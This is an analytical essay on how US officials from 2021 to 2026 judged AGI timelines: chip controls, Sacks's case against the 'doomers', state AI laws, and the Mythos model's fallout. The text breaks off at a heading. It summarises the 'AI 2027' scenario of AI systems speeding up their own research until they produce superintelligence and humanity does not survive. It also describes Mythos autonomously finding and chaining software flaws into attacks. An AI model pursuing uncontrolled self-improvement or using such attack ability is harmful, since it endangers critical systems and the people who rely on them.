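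But officials who expect AGI soon can favor opposite drastic measures. One might want to ban it and another to build it before China does, and a government with both may do very little. Biden's officials did take one large step when they cut China off from the best chips, at a cost to one of America's most valuable companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist" and that Sullivan had to weigh concerns that an AI specialist did not. The final policy was a compromise among people with different beliefs, so its modesty is weak evidence about what Buchanan believed.

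The critics have a better point about measures that would have required no new law and no confrontation with the industry, such as giving White House staff access to the leading models. Buchanan said that his team tried to improve access and found it "a heavy lift". Federal computer security may have made it difficult, but a government that expected AGI within a few years should have made the problem a high priority.

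### Whether "the government" knew

Another objection to the headline is that a government is too large and divided to know something like this, since some of its employees understand AI very well and others have barely thought about it. Buchanan's recollections support this. He named four colleagues who shared his convictions about computing power in 2021, when the rest of the White House was occupied with the pandemic and Afghanistan. He singled out Avril Haines (then Director of National Intelligence), her colleague Charles Luftig, and David Cohen of the CIA among the intelligence leaders who understood the technology.

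A government loses that kind of knowledge when the people who have it leave. Biden's appointees were gone by the end of January 2025, and in February Vice President Vance gave a speech in Paris with quite different priorities. Later that year, Buchanan complained that the National Security Agency had lost its chief AI officer.

The headline would be easier to defend if officials had written the forecast into orders that stayed in force after they left, because the government would then know it in a practical sense. The 2024 national security memorandum came closest to this, but it did not mention AGI. Marcus thought the forecast was wrong but defended the headline on other grounds. He pointed out that Elon Musk, then close to Trump, also said AGI was near, and he guessed that David Sacks agreed. If he was right, near-term AGI had believers in both administrations. But each of them held that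 belief personally, and the Times had no formal assessment to cite.

### Marcus on overconfidence

Marcus published a reply the day after the interview, putting the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He argued that AI systems still lacked four abilities: applying an abstract rule to cases unlike their training examples, reasoning reliably with abstractions, keeping track of individuals and facts without making things up, and understanding complex sentences. He had listed the same four in a 2001 book. Since nobody had solved any of these problems in principle in a quarter of a century, he thought it very unlikely that researchers would solve all of them in three years.

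He also listed evidence that Klein and Buchanan had left out. OpenAI had spent more than two years on a model meant to be GPT-5, then released it as GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews. Musk's Grok 3 was 15 times the size of its predecessor and had disappointed many users. OpenAI's o1-mini still failed at multiplying 20-digit numbers, which any good calculator can do.

The interview was at fault for not telling listeners that many experts disagreed, or why. But Marcus mainly disputed Klein's dates, and his argument counts less against what Buchanan said. Buchanan also doubted that AI would meet the full definition of AGI within four years. He and Marcus disagreed about how much AI could do without meeting that definition.

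They also had different standards in mind. Marcus thought Buchanan's definition of AGI, which is based on what humans can do, was reasonable, but he also held that AGI should not make arithmetic mistakes, which humans make all the time. A system could find software flaws better than nearly any person and transform intelligence work, and still fail his multiplication test.

His examples are also out of date, since they came from models of 2024 and early 2025 and don't show what those of late 2026 can do. He wrote, for instance, that AI was a "long, long, long way" from the originality of top scientists. By the end of 2025, Buchanan could point to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, one of the basic operations in training AI. Buchanan considered it the best evidence so far that AI could speed up its own development, and told ChinaTalk that he saw "no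 signs of AI progress slowing down".

Marcus had praised Buchanan's call for humility as a welcome check on Klein's certainty. Klein then emailed Marcus to say that Marcus may have misunderstood, because Buchanan seemed unsure about what to do, not about when AGI would come. Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. The remark about a 14-point plan fits Klein's reading better. Buchanan did express doubt about timing earlier in the interview, when he discussed the definition of AGI.

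Marcus believed that chip controls and huge data center projects rest "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is near and that language models will produce it. If language models don't, the country will have spent heavily on the wrong technology and neglected research into alternatives. Months later Buchanan replied, much as Sullivan had, that chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions" because the chips have other military uses. The official justification indeed doesn't need them, but Buchanan had told Klein that the controls bought time to prepare for transformative AI, which is a reason only for someone who expects it. Marcus therefore overstated how far the policy depends on AGI, though AGI had more to do with Buchanan's own support for it than he later suggested.

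### Who gains from the forecast

Other critics doubt the motives behind AGI forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which collapses when a product disappoints, from what he calls deep hype. Promoters of deep hype promise to transform civilization at some undefined future time, so nobody can check the promise yet. They can describe AGI as close enough to need money now but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. He argues that announced timelines often follow funding cycles and competition among companies, and notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 while experts still disagreed about what AGI means.

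Belsunces Gonçalves relies on public statements and documents from company leaders and investors. He does not discuss Buchanan or test whether forecasts get shorter when companies need money. One of his own examples fits the theory poorly. In 2011, long before the investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, when it came about eight weeks earlier.

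To apply the argument to Buchanan, a critic has to show what an official gains. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), a security scholar at Georgia Tech, argues that defense offices and contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory in AI just as companies benefit from the prospect of abundance, because both prospects help to sell programs. As a precedent, the AI Now Institute recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a program to make broad advances in AI, partly from fear of Japan, and that the program failed.

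Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, but by AGI he means a single system that exceeds humans in every cognitive ability, which is much more than Buchanan predicted. His main reason is that computers do not care about anything and so cannot exercise judgment as people do, but a program does not have to care about a hospital to find the flaw in its network.

Buchanan had a record to defend, since an early arrival of powerful AI would make the chip controls look farsighted. That self-interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it cannot show that his forecast is false. He also gave the forecast an end date, which people engaged in deep hype are supposed to avoid. But he didn't specify a test, so in January 2029 his critics and supporters may still disagree about whether that year's systems are "extraordinarily capable".

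## The Trump administration rejects the idea of imminent AGI, 2025

Buchanan expected something close to AGI to arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. The officials who took over AI policy from him mostly avoided the subject in early 2025 and talked instead about growth and competition with China. By the end of that summer, two White House AI advisers had publicly rejected the idea that AGI was imminent.

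### Repeal and the Paris speech

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which ended companies' duty to report their largest training runs. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The budget office got 60 days to revise two memoranda on AI. The order is barely two pages long and doesn't address how capable AI will become, so it is consistent with expecting AGI in 2027 and wanting America to build it first.

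Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach at an AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He argued that restrictions would protect established companies, since small firms struggle most with the cost of complying. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States did not, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Britain also declined to endorse it.

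Vance treated AI as a major technology, comparing it to the steam engine. But he also said that it "will never replace human beings", and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. Taken literally, the quoted prediction rules out AGI in METR's sense at any date. But he was probably making a political promise, since he said it while describing a "pro-worker" path for AI.

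### Vance reads a scenario about 2027

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up until they produce superintelligence around the end of 2027. China is close behind the leading American company, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down and make the system safe or keep racing. If they keep racing, humanity does not survive. New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about the forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a May 15 episode of Douthat's podcast. By then Kokotajlo's own best guess had moved to 2028.

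Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome a few days later. In the resulting podcast episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance says he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to that guest's interview. Neither man names the paper, but it was almost certainly "AI 2027".

Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution during the administration. Vance gave no probability. He recalled predictions in the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, and said there are more tellers now than there were then. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who might sleep more and spend their time on the last miles of a delivery. (Teller jobs did grow for decades after the first cash machines, but they have fallen steeply since about 2010, so the example is less reassuring than he suggested.)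 Douthat said this was slow change compared with current predictions, and Vance agreed.

He worried more about AI's effects outside the economy. He feared that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other, and he said people could "very soon" live in a world without cybersecurity, where their bank accounts were no longer safe. Without being asked, he had given a short timeline for one dangerous AI ability, eleven months before he questioned company heads about Mythos.

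Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government could pause development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China. He added that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI, and he hoped Pope Leo XIV would.

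People worried about AI risk disagreed about what Vance's answer meant. Some concluded that "AI 2027" had not persuaded him, because he thought of a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause, given how long Washington has treated new technology as a contest with Beijing. The more hopeful reading fits the transcript slightly better, because Vance accepted the question's premise and named the obstacle that would make him hesitate. But he didn't say he believed Kokotajlo's dates, and his comments about jobs suggest he didn't.

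### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump ordered in January came out on July 23. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed its introduction as the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. Dean Ball, who spent four months at the White House as an AI policy adviser, helped write the plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*.

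The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gives no date for them or for any level of AI ability. AEI, a right-leaning policy institute in Washington, complained that the plan did not seriously engage with the problem of governing AGI or superintelligence. But Biden's 2024 memorandum also avoided both terms, even though some of his advisers thought AGI was close, so the plan's recommendations are better evidence of officials' views than its vocabulary.

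Many of the policies in America's AI Action Plan suit a technology that will spread gradually through the economy. The plan describes slow adoption by large organizations, particularly in fields such as health care, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, rather than a shortage of capable models. It promises that AI will complement Americans' work instead of replacing it. Much of the plan concerns permits for data centers, the electricity grid, apprenticeships for electricians and the sale of American AI abroad.

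Other passages in America's AI Action Plan are consistent with taking short timelines seriously. The plan warned that the most powerful systems might create new national security risks "in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons, and it told CAISI to test frontier models for those risks in partnership with the developers. It argued that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models show what its adversaries will soon have. It acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it asked the Pentagon's research agency to work on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also called for the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and for a new research hub at the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs.

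One recommendation was that every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier model should have access to one. This dealt with Buchanan's old problem of getting such models onto government computers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and worries a lot about its dangers, was pleasantly surprised. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". His reaction suggests that in July 2025 the administration had not yet committed to the view that AGI was far off. It could make modest preparations for dangerous models while telling the public that AI meant jobs and growth.

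### Sacks's case against the "doomers"

In March, Marcus had guessed that Sacks also thought AGI was near. If he was right, Sacks had changed his mind by August 9, when he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many users thought it a smaller advance than the company had led them to expect. Sacks described the situation as neither too hot nor too cold, which gave Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) its title.

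Sacks was attacking a prediction he called "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself repeatedly, soon leave every rival behind, and become a godlike superintelligence. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), an endorsement of his post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the whole argument.

His main evidence was that the leading models had similar scores on the standard tests and that companies kept overtaking one another with each release. He argued that this should not be possible if one of them had achieved take-off. The models were also developing different strengths, such as coding, mathematics or personality, so no single one was becoming all-knowing.

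He expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to spread power further. He estimated that they provided 80 to 90 percent of the capability of the best models for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, a trade-off he thought many customers would accept. He also thought that whoever built the best general model would not take all the profits, because startups would build specialized applications on top of general models to handle the "last mile," the final work needed to complete a particular job.

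Finally, Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. A person had to supply the context, write detailed prompts, verify the output and repeat the process before a business got much value from it. He borrowed the investor Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle" rather than end to end, because a person starts the task and checks the result. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

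He thought the most likely bad outcome was that the state would ally with a dominant AI company and use it for censorship and control. In his view, having five strong American companies made that harder. He conceded that the race was dynamic and "this could change", and that a few companies might dominate the market once the investment boom ended.

This is a reasonable argument against the claim that one company had already taken a commanding lead, but a much weaker one about AGI. Competing models can stay close together while all of them improve faster, so similar scores tell us little about how fast the field is moving. In "AI 2027" the self-improvement that Sacks described becomes decisive in 2027, so its absence in August 2025 could not refute the scenario. Sacks also compared only public models, and OpenAI had an unreleased reasoning model that had performed at gold-medal level on that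 summer's International Mathematical Olympiad.

He also assumed that competition between companies makes AI safer. Competition does make it harder for one firm to gain power over everyone else. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, five rivals will find it harder to stop than a single company would, because each will worry that the others will continue, as Vance worried that China would if the United States paused.

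Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, challenged the czar on jobs, citing a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The consultancy found that layoffs rose 140 percent in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". That category can include much besides AI, and companies tend to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway, so the survey is limited evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

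Sacks became more combative. In November he attributed the public's fear of AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

### What "imminent" meant

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. In the weeks after GPT-5's release, he wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised a longer explanation. At the time, the only evidence his critics could find for the claim was GPT-5 itself.

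Mowshowitz replied that this depended on the meaning of "imminent". If Krishnan meant within six months, or perhaps a year, he had a reasonable case, because GPT-5 showed roughly what OpenAI had ready. But Mowshowitz argued that national policy need not change based on whether AGI is six months or three years away. He complained that officials had refuted a very narrow claim and were then planning as though AGI were decades away.

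He also denied that GPT-5 was disappointing relative to the trend. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the same kind of improvement in smaller steps and noticed it less. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to be cheap and fast to run, which made it a poor test of how capable a larger model might be.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Mowshowitz said that the events of that summer had modestly lengthened his own timeline. He doubted Anthropic's expectation that powerful AI might exist by the end of 2026, and he pointed out that its chief executive had already been wrong about how soon AI would write 90 percent of code. Even Marcus, who wrote in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, put AGI about 8 to 15 years away, which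 is within the working lives of most current government staff.

The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Krishnan seems to have wanted believers to show that AGI was coming before officials acted on it. Mowshowitz thought a substantial chance of AGI within a few years was enough to justify preparation. He was right on this point, because governments routinely prepare for wars and epidemics they do not expect in any given year. One disappointing product could reasonably lower the probability of AGI by 2028, but not to near zero.

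### Chip sales to China

Strict chip controls make the most sense to people who expect AGI soon, while looser controls make the most sense to those who expect a long commercial contest. In 2025 the administration first tightened the controls, then moved toward loosening them.

| Month in 2025 | Decision |
|---|---|
| April | The administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's limits, which in effect stops sales to China |
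| May | Commerce drops Biden's AI diffusion rule |
| July | Nvidia announces that Washington will let it sell the H20 to China again |
| August | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales |
| December | Trump says he will let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 percent of the revenue |

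Officials' explanations for allowing H20 sales to China had little to do with AGI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also connected the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Sacks argued that a ban would give the entire Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and Trump called the H20 obsolete.

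The link between chip sales and AGI timelines came from critics. Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating Nvidia's arguments almost word for word, and thought that the dismissal of imminent AGI served as an intellectual justification for the sales. The Brookings essay on the later decision to sell better chips made the same connection approvingly. Both connections are inferences. Sacks did not mention chip exports in his August post, and the H20 decision came before GPT-5, so disappointment with that model cannot have caused it.

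Another, simpler explanation is commercial. Nvidia had warned investors in April that the H20 restriction would cost it up to $5.5 billion, its chief executive could speak to Trump directly, and the government ended up with 15 percent of the sales. A president with no opinion about AGI could have found that a very good price, though one who firmly expected AGI by 2028 should have thought it too low.

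The decisions were also in tension with the AI Action Plan, published nine days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. The plan called denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries a matter of national security. It proposed checking the location of chips to catch smugglers and adding controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. Officials could reconcile the two by arguing that the H20 was not advanced enough to matter, but that argument is harder to make for the H200. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so Lutnick's strategy of keeping them dependent on it had little success.

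### The fight over state AI laws

The other large dispute of 2025 was over whether states could regulate AI while Congress did not. In May, House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the clause.

Some opponents of the clause did object because of how quickly AI might advance. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that it was dangerous to tie the states' hands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a ten-year freeze was far too blunt because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. The freeze would have seemed much less alarming to someone who expected AI to improve slowly.

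The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. CSET compared this with the clause that had failed in Congress and thought it unclear whether an executive-branch effort would meet the same resistance. On December 11 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their federal broadband funding at risk. A photograph in The Jerusalem Post shows Krishnan, who had worked on a national framework for AI rules, in the Oval Office for the signing. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for such a framework, according to *Understanding America's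 AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026).

Officials mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would burden startups and help China. But their case also drew on Sacks's view of AI's dangers, more openly than the chip decisions did. The news digest *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, from Improve the News, summarizes the Republican case that the real threat is AI that distorts the truth for political ends, that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" push developers in that direction, and that a single federal standard would prevent it. Trump's December order likewise said that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

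This reasoning doesn't apply to state laws with other aims, such as the one California passed in September 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents. The law applies above the same computing threshold as the reporting rule that Trump had abolished. An official who took AGI by 2028 seriously might still have wanted one national law, but would have wanted it in place before attacking California's.

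Krishnan and Sacks may also have had commercial motives. Krishnan had been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and lobbied for a single federal standard. Sacks was also a venture capitalist. Lichtenberg reports that Sacks's firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House, but venture capital profits if startups succeed by building on cheap general models, the future Sacks described in August. Neither man's background proves that he was insincere, since investors may choose their investments because of what they believe about AI.

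Sacks still disliked regulation after he left the White House. He reportedly helped delay an AI security order in 2026, and that August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

### Sacks's claims in late 2026

Fifteen months after the August post, Sacks's observation about competition still held, and no company had left the others behind. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as its top three, and Google had briefly led the same index a few weeks earlier. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December that the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. But that model came from the Chinese company Moonshot,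 and the best American open model was about six months behind, so open models were not spreading power quite as an American official would have wanted.

The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account of the findings. This supports what Sacks said about human supervision, and it comes from a company with strong reasons to automate. But in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, and METR had found a marked acceleration at Anthropic. Several companies may be speeding up at the same time, a possibility Sacks's argument left out.

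His claim that AI does not work end to end has aged worst. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. Sacks could hardly have asked for better support. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, which amounts to four doublings in about thirteen months. (The score cannot keep doubling, since one more would take it to 83 percent and the next past 100.)

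The same results show a larger gap between models than the general rankings do. Anthropic's previous model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent, though Fable 5.2 was newer than both, which may explain some of the gap. Agents still failed on most projects, and people still wrote the briefs and judged the work. But for about two projects in five, a client could have handed over the brief and received work as good as a professional's, without the rounds of prompting and checking that Sacks had thought necessary.

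## A new model changes officials' minds, January to June 2026

The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos, an AI model Anthropic had announced that same day. Eight months earlier, David Sacks had declared the "doomers" wrong. By June, Mythos had led Trump to sign an order on testing AI models before release, though he had abolished Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office. Senior officials clearly came to see AI as more dangerous that spring, but nearly everything they said was about hacking, and none of the officials who led the response is on record with a new date for AGI.

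### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Mythos came from Anthropic, a company the government was trying to stop using. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed around the start of March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped defense contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received that label before. Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic, but a court blocked his ban within weeks. The Pentagon's label lasted until August, when a federal court ruled against it.

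Some officials who disliked Anthropic still wanted its software. A defense official says in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the contract talks had continued only because "these guys are that good". The quarrel also gave officials a reason to doubt what Anthropic told them about Mythos. One accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using the model to "find friendly ears in the government".

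### What Mythos could do

Mythos was the kind of AI system Buchanan had described a year earlier, one that could find software flaws on its own. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some of the flaws were in open-source code that human experts had been checking for decades.

Attackers often need several flaws for one attack. For example, one flaw might let a malicious web page run code inside a browser, and another might let that code reach the rest of the computer. Mythos could find the flaws and combine them into a working attack without a person guiding each step. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's security team broke into a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's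 bank.

Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software first. To give them a head start, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to 12 technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, in a program called Project Glasswing. But Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within a few months, according to Fortune (2026). He expected open-weight models from China to match it a year to a year and a half after that.

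Officials had evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. The National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and within weeks OpenAI had a model with similar abilities.

### February to April

White House officials knew about Mythos in February, according to a Politico report cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, and Anthropic briefed senior officials before the announcement. In April, concern about Mythos reached the top of the administration.

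Vance became alarmed after a White House briefing on what the newest models could do. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes the call that followed with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. Vance told them that such models could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns, whose local governments could not cope with an attack. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were also on the call, which Horizon's guide places before Mythos's release.

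Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the bank executives at the Treasury on April 7 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Most of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic. That is a fair inference, since the Federal Reserve had no part in the feud.

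*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent became worried after banks warned him that advanced models could expose weaknesses in the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.6 trillion each business day. Private alternatives exist but could not handle all of that if Fedwire failed, so a Treasury secretary could worry about this risk without having any opinion about AGI.

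Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke on April 10 of "a sense of urgency". Four days later, in an appearance covered in Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026), Bessent made the "step function" remark about Mythos and put the American lead over China at three to six months. He also said that AI advances in such large multiples that a country left behind would find it "very difficult to catch up". Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because a lead of three to six months is small.

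On April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, met Amodei. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* said the problem had gone up to Wiles so she could "hear Dario out" and work out which claims were nonsense. Both sides called the meeting productive. By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. One source in Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described this as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

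At the same time, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with about 120 organizations instead of 50. In two months the administration had gone from expelling Anthropic's models to wanting to use them and control who else had access.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a formal government review of new models. On May 6 Hassett told Fox Business that future AI systems might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration does not let companies sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe and effective. A similar rule for AI would require a license for every powerful model, which would go further than anything Biden had done.

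Wiles seldom posts on social media, but within hours she posted to deny that Trump wanted to favor some companies over others. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Officials may in fact have been discussing one, since Ramkumar and colleagues also reported that they were weighing a formal oversight process. The speed of the retreat suggests that licensing had little support among the people closest to Trump.

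Sacks, who had left the White House in March, objected to the alarm as well as the policy. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said on his podcast, and he thought it wasn't one if companies and agencies used the new tools to strengthen their defenses. He did not dispute the models' abilities, and told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months and that the country should harden its computer systems now. He and Vance could agree on the danger and still disagree about reviewing American models, because a review in Washington would not affect a model trained in China.

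### Commerce against the security agencies

Officials also fought over who should do the testing. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so CAISI now had agreements with all the leading American developers. A few days later CAISI's staff took the announcement down on instructions from more senior officials. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN account from August, that the White House had asked for the deletion because the agreements would conflict with the planned executive order.

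Cairncross's office had a rival plan to build a large center for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One person described the resulting struggle to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku as a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

Supporters of the intelligence center could argue that AI hacking had become a national security problem and that the spy agencies employ many of the government's best hackers. Some people in those agencies also wanted testing to be mandatory, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Commerce officials replied that CAISI already had a working evaluation system and the experts to run it. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that they feared companies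 would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

Both sides had a point. Only an agency with access to secrets can check, for example, whether a model knows classified information. But CAISI depended on the companies' trust, and secrecy rules would make it harder to share results with them. CAISI was poorly placed to fight, with about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

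The quarrel limited what the public could learn. After losing its web page, CAISI had to stop talking to the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The signing Trump canceled

By the third week of May, the White House had drafted an order, set a date for the signing ceremony and drawn up a guest list of chief executives. On May 21, hours before the ceremony, Trump called it off, saying he worried the order would weaken America's advantage in AI.

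Sacks had telephoned the president. A senior official told Politico that Sacks had supported the draft, "thought better of it" and told the president he was making a mistake. The official also said all the companies had agreed to follow the voluntary terms. But people familiar with the talks told WIRED that companies had joined Sacks in warning that 90 days of government access was too long. Both accounts may be true, since a company can agree to terms it would still like weakened.

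Officials described three camps to Politico. Sacks wanted the government to stay out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his research chief, Emil Michael, thought the draft too weak and feared that rivals would exploit American models. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to show the government their work voluntarily, though one official thought Wiles was more hawkish. Hegseth's fight with Anthropic was over safety restrictions that limited what the military could do, so he could consistently want tight limits on everyone else.

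WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the draft. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so it could not put off an order forever. On June 1, Trump's aides met at the White House with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days, approved the order that night and signed it the next day.

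The fight over a 90-day or 30-day review makes more sense given Bessent's estimate that the American lead was three to six months. A 90-day delay would use up half to all of a lead that size, and a 30-day delay a sixth to a third. But a review uses up that time only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. After announcing Mythos, Anthropic waited two months to offer the public a version with safeguards, though no order required it to.

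### What the order provides

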